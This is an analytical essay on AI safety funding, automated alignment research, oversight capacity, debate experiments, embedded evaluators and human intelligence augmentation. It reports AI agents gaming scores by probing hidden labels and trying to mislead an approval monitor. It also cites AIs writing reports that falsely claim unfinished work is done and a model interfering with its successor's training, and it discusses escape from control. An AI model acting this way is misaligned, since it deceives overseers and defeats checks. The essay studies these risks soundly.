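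The 0.97 figure probably overstates the achievement. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adapt to the test. Some worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. On a coding task, others found the right labels by running the code, without using the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. They also tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of problem, and one worked for both mathematics and coding, but the other worked only for mathematics. When they applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 in the company's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance.

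Chen and colleagues set a broader task and guarded it better against cheating. They chose ten alignment failures, such as deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small public model, for up to 48 hours. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. On each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

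(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The researchers combined three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which penalises a method for doing badly on any one of them. For example, results of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40. A method scored zero if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The researchers also hid one safety benchmark from the agents.

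The best methods achieved between 26 percent of the possible improvement, for flattery, and 96 percent, for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its success is measured. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, though these were still tiny compared with frontier models.

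For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

The comparison favored the agents. The people could not see how their ideas performed and then revise them, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. They paid people $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, not counting the chips, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

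In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 percent of the safety gap on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent. This is the closest test so far of the developers' plan to have each generation of AI help align a stronger one. But Sonnet chose its data to do well on that audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Nobody checked whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The web version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*.

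A safety funder could pay for much of this work without investing in an AI company. The main experiment used public models, and anybody can pay to use a released Claude model. Only the last experiment needed access to an unreleased version. Chen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, so the results came from investment in people as well as in AI.

### A comparison with mathematics

AI's results in mathematics in the autumn of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that only more intelligent people could supply insights beyond the reach of the best living researchers. One argument for augmentation depends on that claim, and on the further claim that alignment needs such insights.

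In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly a computer can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Some of the most gifted people alive had worked on these problems, and solving them did not require augmenting any mathematicians.

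Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting its author. OpenAI's answer to the Hirsch conjecture, for example, passed a check by a program called Lean. The author writes the claim and every step of the argument in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. A proof that passes is sound even if the AI that wrote it was careless or dishonest. People only have to check that the formal claim means what they think it means.

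Alignment proposals can't be checked the way mathematical proofs can. Nobody has written a formal statement of what it would mean for an AI to pursue what its developers intend, let alone proved one for a network with billions of parameters. Researchers can measure how a model behaves in a sample of situations, but it may behave differently elsewhere, especially if it can recognise when it is being tested. A wrong proof usually just delays mathematicians, but the decisive evidence about a superintelligent system might come only after its release, when a mistake could be impossible to correct.

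A reliable check also makes AI easier to train. A company can have a model attempt millions of proofs and reward the correct ones, but it cannot reward correct solutions to alignment if nobody can tell which ones are correct. Work without a firm test can go badly wrong. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems writing reports that convinced reviewers that unfinished work was done, sometimes even when the reviewer was looking for that kind of cheating.

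Some alignment research falls between these extremes. Lean can check a theorem about an idealised agent, but people must still decide whether a real model resembles that agent. The failures that Chen and colleagues studied have benchmarks, which provide some evidence, though less than a proof would. The mathematical results therefore weaken the case for augmenting people to produce ideas, but have little effect on the case for augmenting them to judge ideas that have no test.

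### Faster AI and more competition

Spending on frontier AI gives safety researchers frontier models to study, but it also brings more powerful AI sooner. The best evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

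The main measure of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively judges that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

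Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, secrecy may be the safer choice, but it also protects the company's commercial lead.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, has estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Progress in AI comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing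 power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally:

rate of improvement = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

A company would need four to nine times as much labour to improve methods two to three times as fast with the same computing power. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This estimate is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

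Safety researchers at the company can use the same tools, so their work should speed up too, though maybe not as much. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, because the most serious failures may show up only when an AI works for days on a task, and researchers would need many such runs to study them. Capabilities researchers usually get results sooner. Safety research could therefore fall further behind capabilities research even if AI made it several times faster.

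Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed an early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for investors that it had met the policy's threshold, based on its expectations for future models.

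How much safety spending adds to this acceleration depends on what the money buys. A grant to study deception in an existing model probably does little to speed up the company that built it. Helping a new company build frontier models adds a competitor, and its rivals may speed up in response. Supporters of such funding would answer that less careful companies would have built the same models anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so people have to judge how much acceleration it caused. A safety-minded funder's share of that acceleration may be small, since commercial investors would probably supply most of the money anyway.

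### Would an AI that could solve alignment already be dangerous?

Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a halt to frontier AI, reject the plan to have AI do the decisive alignment research. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another supplement to their book, they argue that the best human researchers are nowhere near solving alignment, so an AI that could solve it would have to be intelligent enough to be dangerous. In their view, developers could not avoid this by training an AI to be good only at alignment, because they have no known correct solutions to train it on. Developers also could not tell whether the AI's proposal was safe.

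Yudkowsky and Soares point out that alchemists could not tell a convincing theory of making gold from a correct one. Modern alignment researchers may be in the same position, and a failure with superintelligence would be fatal. The two expect people augmented to a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann to be better at noticing their own errors, and to keep ordinary human motives. But they are very unsure whether augmentation would work, and think that even augmented researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment.

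The developers reply that AI doesn't have to solve the whole problem at once. Current systems can work on the parts whose results can be scored, which frees people for the vaguer questions. Wen and colleagues also think that a general solution to weak supervision would help people supervise work that can't be scored. As models improve, each one could help align a slightly stronger successor, while monitoring programs look for cheating.

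Chen and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Their monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent just resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its proposals. None of these attempts became a method the researchers reported. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined system might tamper with the scoring itself.

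Some people inside the companies share part of the worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) says he considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. He and Yudkowsky might therefore agree that today's models can do useful safety research.

The disagreement is mainly about whether the hardest part of alignment can be broken into pieces that people can check. If it can, AI systems too weak to cause a catastrophe might finish much of the work, as they already have on some measurable failures. If it needs a single deep insight that nobody can verify, success on benchmarks is little evidence of progress, and the AI that offers the insight may be untrustworthy. The experiments so far cannot settle this because researchers deliberately chose problems that could be scored.

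### How much of the money goes to safety

No leading AI company is known to publish a regular breakdown of how much of its money, staff or computing power goes to safety. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts Google DeepMind's stated 2024 spending at £1.3 billion, but notes that this omits most of the real cost, such as the computing for its Gemini models. The figure also covers the whole company, not just its safety work.

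OpenAI made the best-known promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), committing 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new alignment team over four years. In 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received that much, according to people familiar with its work. The promise covered only computing power secured by 2023, so even if OpenAI had kept it, the team's share of the total would have shrunk as the company grew. If the total grew tenfold, the original 20 percent would become 2 percent.

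Staff numbers are a little easier to estimate. By one estimate, about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, so the companies' safety teams together would have had fewer than that. But companies can define safety broadly or narrowly. For example, they could reasonably count the cost of teaching Claude not to blackmail anyone as safety work or as product development.

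Published research doesn't show the spending either. At half an hour of training each, Chen and colleagues' 1,601 methods would have taken about 800 hours on a single chip, a trivial amount for a company that trains frontier models.

The missing figure matters most to someone considering investing in an AI company for the sake of safety. If the company spent, hypothetically, 5 percent of its money on safety, an extra $100 million would buy $5 million of safety work and $95 million of everything else, most of which would make AI more powerful or help sell it. The same $100 million in direct grants could all go to safety research. To prefer the company, the investor would have to believe that its influence on rivals and governments, or the access it gives its researchers, makes up the difference and outweighs the harm from speeding up AI.

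## Whether people can still check what AI does

AI companies plan to have AI systems do much of their alignment research, but people would still have to judge the results. Governments face a similar task when they assess whether a model is dangerous. Both need oversight capacity, which means how much and how well people and institutions can check AI systems. It depends on how many checkers there are, how skilled they are, and what evidence, legal powers and tools they have.

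A weakness in one of these can waste strength in the others. If faults occur evenly throughout an AI's work, then:

share of faults caught = share of work examined × share with enough evidence to judge × chance of noticing a fault

In a hypothetical example, inspectors examine 20 percent of the work, have enough evidence to judge half of what they examine, and notice 60 percent of the faults they could find. They catch 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6 percent, of all the faults. If they noticed every fault they could find, they would catch 10 percent. Twice as many inspectors with the original skill, examining 40 percent of the work, would catch 12 percent. Human intelligence augmentation mainly improves the chance of noticing a fault, so its value depends on whether skill is what limits oversight. Catching a fault also achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it.

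### More output than reviewers can read

Theoretical computer science shows how quickly AI can produce more papers than reviewers can check. STOC, a leading conference in the field, received about 800 submissions for each of its last two editions. In November 2026, the public list *STOC 2027 Submissions* showed 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, reviewers will have to write about 2,600 more than they did for each of those editions.

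*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's programme committee now limits authors to five submissions and publishes the submissions with the authors' names. Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains the work, so authors have to show that they understand it before a reviewer spends days finding out whether they do.

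More capable reviewers would help only for a while. Reviewers who worked twice as fast could handle this year's increase in submissions, but not another doubling. AI output can double within a year, while a person born from an embryo selected today for its genes would not review papers until the late 2040s. Rules that reduce the number of bad papers, or make authors do more of the checking, can take effect in months.

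Adding people can also improve accuracy, because several can judge the same case. If 15 people are each right 60 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 79 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 60 percent of the time.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives an example of shared mistakes. Fifteen people predicted the results of 50 past A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. All fifteen had at least two years' experience with such tests, but they were right 48.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing, and their majority vote was right in 24 of the 50 cases. A government that hires a hundred evaluators with the same training and assumptions may gain much less than it expects.

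The public bodies that check frontier models are small. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and many worked on other parts of AI policy. The US Congress provided up to $10 million for 2024 to the body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These figures are one or two years old, and the bodies may have grown since.

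Lower pay makes it harder for government institutes to grow. In 2025 the UK institute advertised research jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, while Anthropic often offered more than $300,000, excluding shares, for research jobs in the United States. Paying 100 researchers an extra £200,000 each would cost £20 million a year, which is almost a third of the UK institute's budget but very little for an AI company. Making people more capable would not close this gap, because companies would probably offer even more to exceptionally able researchers. A government could get more checkers sooner by changing its pay rules.

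### Weaker judges and stronger systems

Skill matters most when an AI knows more than the person checking it. Researchers study this situation by having a person or a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of the stronger model argue for opposite answers, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong.

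The early results were mixed. In several experiments from 2023 and 2024, debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people who heard a single adviser often went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. But debate may have helped mainly by bringing out quotations from the hidden text. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave judges all the information in 2024, debate did not consistently make them more accurate than answering alone.

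In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people and no hidden text. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false belief about the subject. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Other participants heard from a single adviser, and the researchers also tried several AI models as judges.

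*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a similar experiment with claims about COVID-19. Debate helped people who began with mainstream views, while a single adviser made them less accurate.

| Subject | Judge | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known science | People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known science | People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
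| Little-known science | Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Little-known science | GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Little-known science | Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| COVID-19 claims | People with mainstream views | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| COVID-19 claims | People with mainstream views | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so debate took people from below chance to somewhat above it on the little-known science. Voting worked better than discussion, which added nothing to what people had learned from the debate. Even the groups that voted were less accurate than the AI judges had been before any debate. That comparison is unfair to the people, though, because the researchers had arranged for half of them to start out wrong.

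Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Of the people who judged after a debate, 61 percent were right, compared with 75 percent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An institution could therefore act on the confident judgements and investigate the rest, but the rest made up almost three-quarters of the total.

Debate did not reliably help the AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved, but none of the three small open models did. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, though that could have been chance. This is a problem for companies because AI judges are the cheapest way to check more work.

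Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why only some AI judges benefit from debate. They used programming problems and logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. For three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the proposer. The critic made no difference for the other two pairs.

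The judges benefited only when the critic was better than they were at spotting wrong answers, and when they checked the critic's objections instead of treating them as one more opinion. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and it is easier to check an objection in a programming problem than in an argument about whether a future AI would be loyal. But a single critique gave most of the benefit, so a company could skip the longer and more expensive exchanges.

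Critiques also have limits. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four ways to supervise a stronger system. Debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

People may also find it hard to disagree with an AI that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always. In one study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75 percent correctly. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not make them more accurate overall, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong. In a second study, people did their own research online and became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

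Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an encouraging 2022 experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Much of the gain may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy helps only while people can correctly answer some questions the model gets wrong, and for factual questions there are fewer of these each year.

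It is unclear how much better exceptionally able people would do. The human judges in these experiments were mostly online volunteers without special knowledge of the subject. More capable judges could follow harder arguments and would probably check more of them correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that augmented people would also be better at noticing their own errors, which would help with the overconfidence that Recchia and colleagues observed. But nobody has augmented anyone enough to test this. A cheaper first step would be to repeat the debate experiments with olympiad medallists or leading scientists. If they did little better than the volunteers, the case for augmenting overseers would be weaker.

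Experts can also spread their skill by teaching it to AI judges. In a preliminary comparison in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a Claude-based judge with guidance from experts ranked sources much as the experts did, with a correlation of 0.76. Two AI judges without that guidance had correlations of 0.27 and 0.59. The guided judge's correlation with the experts was only 0.37 for the quality of sourcing in a whole answer. A few skilled people can use such judges to influence far more decisions than they could make themselves, but an AI judge that copies the experts will also copy their mistakes.

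### What outside evaluators can see

Even the best inspector cannot judge evidence that a company withholds. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the finished model, a version without some of the safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report.

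Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses much of the danger. A model can do harm inside a company long before its release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. The paper's main example is a 2026 attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, which arose at a much earlier stage of development than outside testers usually examine.

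In the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes.

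Anthropic can still require redactions, as it did for METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up the company's own AI research. METR had the right to disclose the existence of the redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine attempts to align or control them, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when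 OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anybody could detect it from the models' reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Critics think these arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage employees from reporting problems. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen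 the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme does not keep Altman's promise, but welcomes it because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. The weakness of voluntary access is that the company can narrow it or decline to renew a pilot, perhaps just when the evaluators have found something serious.

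Legal powers would make access more dependable. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about the most capable models, evaluate them itself, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The British and American institutes have mostly relied on voluntary agreements with companies.

More capable people would do little to remove this limit. They could ask better questions and infer more from incomplete evidence, and Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that expertise matters alongside access. But even a team that can spot deception in a model's reasoning needs to see that reasoning, and only the company or a law can grant that access. Embedding six evaluators costs little, even at a company's salaries, so better access may be one of the cheapest ways to increase oversight capacity.

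### Working with AI help

AI tools could ease the shortages of both time and skill, but a person with an AI assistant is often less accurate than the assistant alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The combinations tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to do better when creating something, such as a text. They usually did well if the person was better than the AI, but if the AI was better, the person tended to reduce its accuracy.

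These results are discouraging because oversight involves making decisions, often about systems that are better than their overseers. But the AI systems in the studies are now old, and the review found no clear loss or gain in the most recent group.

Later experiments have tested stronger models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception. The people's majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time and the model's 68.9 percent. Using confidence ratings to choose between the two answers raised accuracy only to 69.3 percent. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify those questions.

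Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7 percent. They gained mainly when the model's suggestions were right, and the improvement when they were wrong was small enough to be due to chance.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to real oversight, such as recognising lies and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Committees of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 65.3 percent. The people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of items, so always choosing the correct answer when the two disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78 percent. People working alone were right on 36.7 percent of the items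 that Sonnet got wrong.

Shi and colleagues then showed people three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5 to 61.7 percent, but the overall figure hides two larger changes:

overall accuracy = (share AI gets right × people's accuracy there) + (share AI gets wrong × people's accuracy there)

without help: (0.653 × 0.762) + (0.347 × 0.367) ≈ 0.625

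with help: (0.653 × 0.835) + (0.347 × 0.206) ≈ 0.617

People agreed with Sonnet more often when it was right, but corrected far fewer of its errors. The drop in corrections matters more for oversight, because a checker who repeats the AI's mistakes adds nothing. With this help, people also recognised 81.2 percent of detailed unsafe plans, down from 89.7 percent. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison between groups does not establish that the assistance caused the differences.

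Better displays do not necessarily solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed a screen that showed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

Some cases are more hopeful. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked requests for a court to rule against a defendant who had not responded. The AI assistant alone did better than unaided people on every legal requirement, but people working with it did better than the assistant alone on most of them. They accepted some bad recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes. The task may have suited them because each requirement was a specific question, whereas someone looking for deception may not know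 what to look for.

An AI assistant might therefore help overseers more by giving them evidence than by giving them answers. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results without the model's verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. Both changes would be cheap to test.

### Amplifying judgement or replacing it

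A tool that doesn't make its user more capable, like Erler and Müller's calculator, does no harm as long as it is reliable. Failing to make the user more capable is a bigger problem if the tool is an AI system and the user's job is to notice when AI is wrong.

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose two tests that separate the cases. A tool amplifies judgement if the person and the AI together do better than either could alone, and if the person's unaided ability stays the same or improves. If that ability declines, the tool is gradually replacing the person's judgement, even if the combined results look good. They measure the gain as:

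(combined score − better of the two separate scores) / better of the two separate scores

For Xu and colleagues' combination of people and GPT-5-mini, this gives (69.3 − 68.9) / 68.9, a gain of 0.6 percent. For the people who saw Sonnet's answers, it gives (61.7 − 65.3) / 65.3, a loss of 5.5 percent. Di Santi and Florida would measure unaided ability by testing people without the AI from time to time. They have tried their measures only in a simulation, but other researchers have run similar tests on real people.

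The best-known evidence on whether using AI weakens people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for some patients. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months. But the study was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the decline.

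*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 programmers worked on tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill an overseer needs most. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. Those who asked it for explanations scored much better than those who had it write the code, so how people use a tool may matter more than whether they have one.

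Trials of AI tutors support the same conclusion and test whether AI could be a cheap form of augmentation. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (2026) reports that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led the use of its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found in *One Click Away* that an online course produced similarly small gains with or without an AI tutor, which students seldom used. Comparing sections of the same course at a US university, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

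All three trials were randomised, so differences in how keen the students were are unlikely to explain the results. Teachers in Sierra Leone may have kept pupils working through the problems, while some university students may have let the tutor do the thinking, but the trials do not establish this. The trials also did not measure general intelligence, so an effect of 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics does not amount to 4 IQ points.

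In Sierra Leone, the stronger students gained most. If the same is true of people who check AI, education and talent search would make AI tools more valuable to them, and spending on either people or tools would raise the return on the other. A funder could find out by giving the same tool to overseers of different ability, then testing them without it a few months later.

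## Whether more capable people would speed safety more than AI

If more capable people get more out of AI tools, augmentation will help the engineers who build powerful AI as well as the people who check it. Greater intelligence would also help both groups without any tools. Augmentation therefore makes the arrival of advanced AI safer only if it helps safety work more than it helps AI development.

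### Changing the order of arrival

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) had a name for differential development, the rule of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, before *Superintelligence* was written. Bostrom thought people probably couldn't stop a technology with large commercial potential, but could influence how fast different technologies develop and sometimes which comes first.

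*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the relative timing of innovations to reduce a specific risk. This would mean bringing forward safety technologies, which make a risky technology less harmful (as carbon capture does for a coal power station), defensive technologies such as vaccines, and substitutes such as wind power. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, illustrates how much the order can matter by noting that people could have invented vaccines before they began to cross oceans, which would have prevented the pandemics that devastated the Americas.

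Human intelligence contributes to nearly all research, so it doesn't fit any of these categories. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended promoting both intelligence augmentation and superintelligence because each could reduce many risks at once. He expected superintelligence to help people deal with the dangers of nanotechnology. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective. He finds that well-informed people also disagree about brain-computer interfaces, which might help people keep up with AI but might also let companies or governments influence users' minds. He concludes that funders should keep checking whether a technology they regard as protective really is.

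### A race between safety and AI

A simple model shows what augmentation would have to achieve. Suppose safety research needs another 20 years of work at today's pace, while dangerous AI needs 15. (Nobody knows the real numbers.) If augmentation multiplies the speed of safety research by s and the speed of AI by a, safety is ready first when:

20 / s < 15 / a, or s / a > 1.33

| | Speed of safety (s) | Speed of AI (a) | Safety ready after | Dangerous AI after |
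|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 1 | 1 | 20 years | 15 years |
| Both 50 percent faster | 1.5 | 1.5 | 13.3 years | 10 years |
| Safety twice as fast, AI 40 percent faster | 2 | 1.4 | 10 years | 10.7 years |

An equal speed-up narrows the gap from 5 years to 3.3, but AI still arrives first. Safety arrives first only in the last row, by less than nine months. Even there, the two would arrive together if dangerous AI were 14 years away instead of 15.

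Some protections take the same time however able researchers are. Suppose a law against training dangerous AI takes 12 years to draft, pass and enforce. Without augmentation, dangerous AI arrives in 15 years, three years after the law takes effect. If augmentation speeds up both safety research and AI development by 50 percent, dangerous AI arrives in 10 years, two years before the law. Developments that help offence and defence equally, which Bostrom called "neutral" for security in 2002, are neutral only if every part of the defence speeds up.

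In the model, augmentation starts at once. If augmented researchers only start work after ten years, AI will have five years of work left and safety will have ten, so s would have to be more than twice a for safety to finish first.

Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid the race by halting AI development first. For anyone who expects AI development to continue, the case for augmentation depends on s, a, and how much of the protective work takes a fixed amount of time.

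### Why safety might gain more

Benson-Tilsen, who favours genetic work on embryos, gives his main reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is existential risk). He argues that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but operating on one requires knowing where to cut and what to do next.

Safety researchers may also get only one attempt. AI developers can build a system, see where it fails and improve the next one, because their failures so far have not killed everyone. Nobody could learn this way from a superintelligent system that escaped control. Without trial and error, safety researchers need more theory and foresight, and Benson-Tilsen expects intelligence to help most with these.

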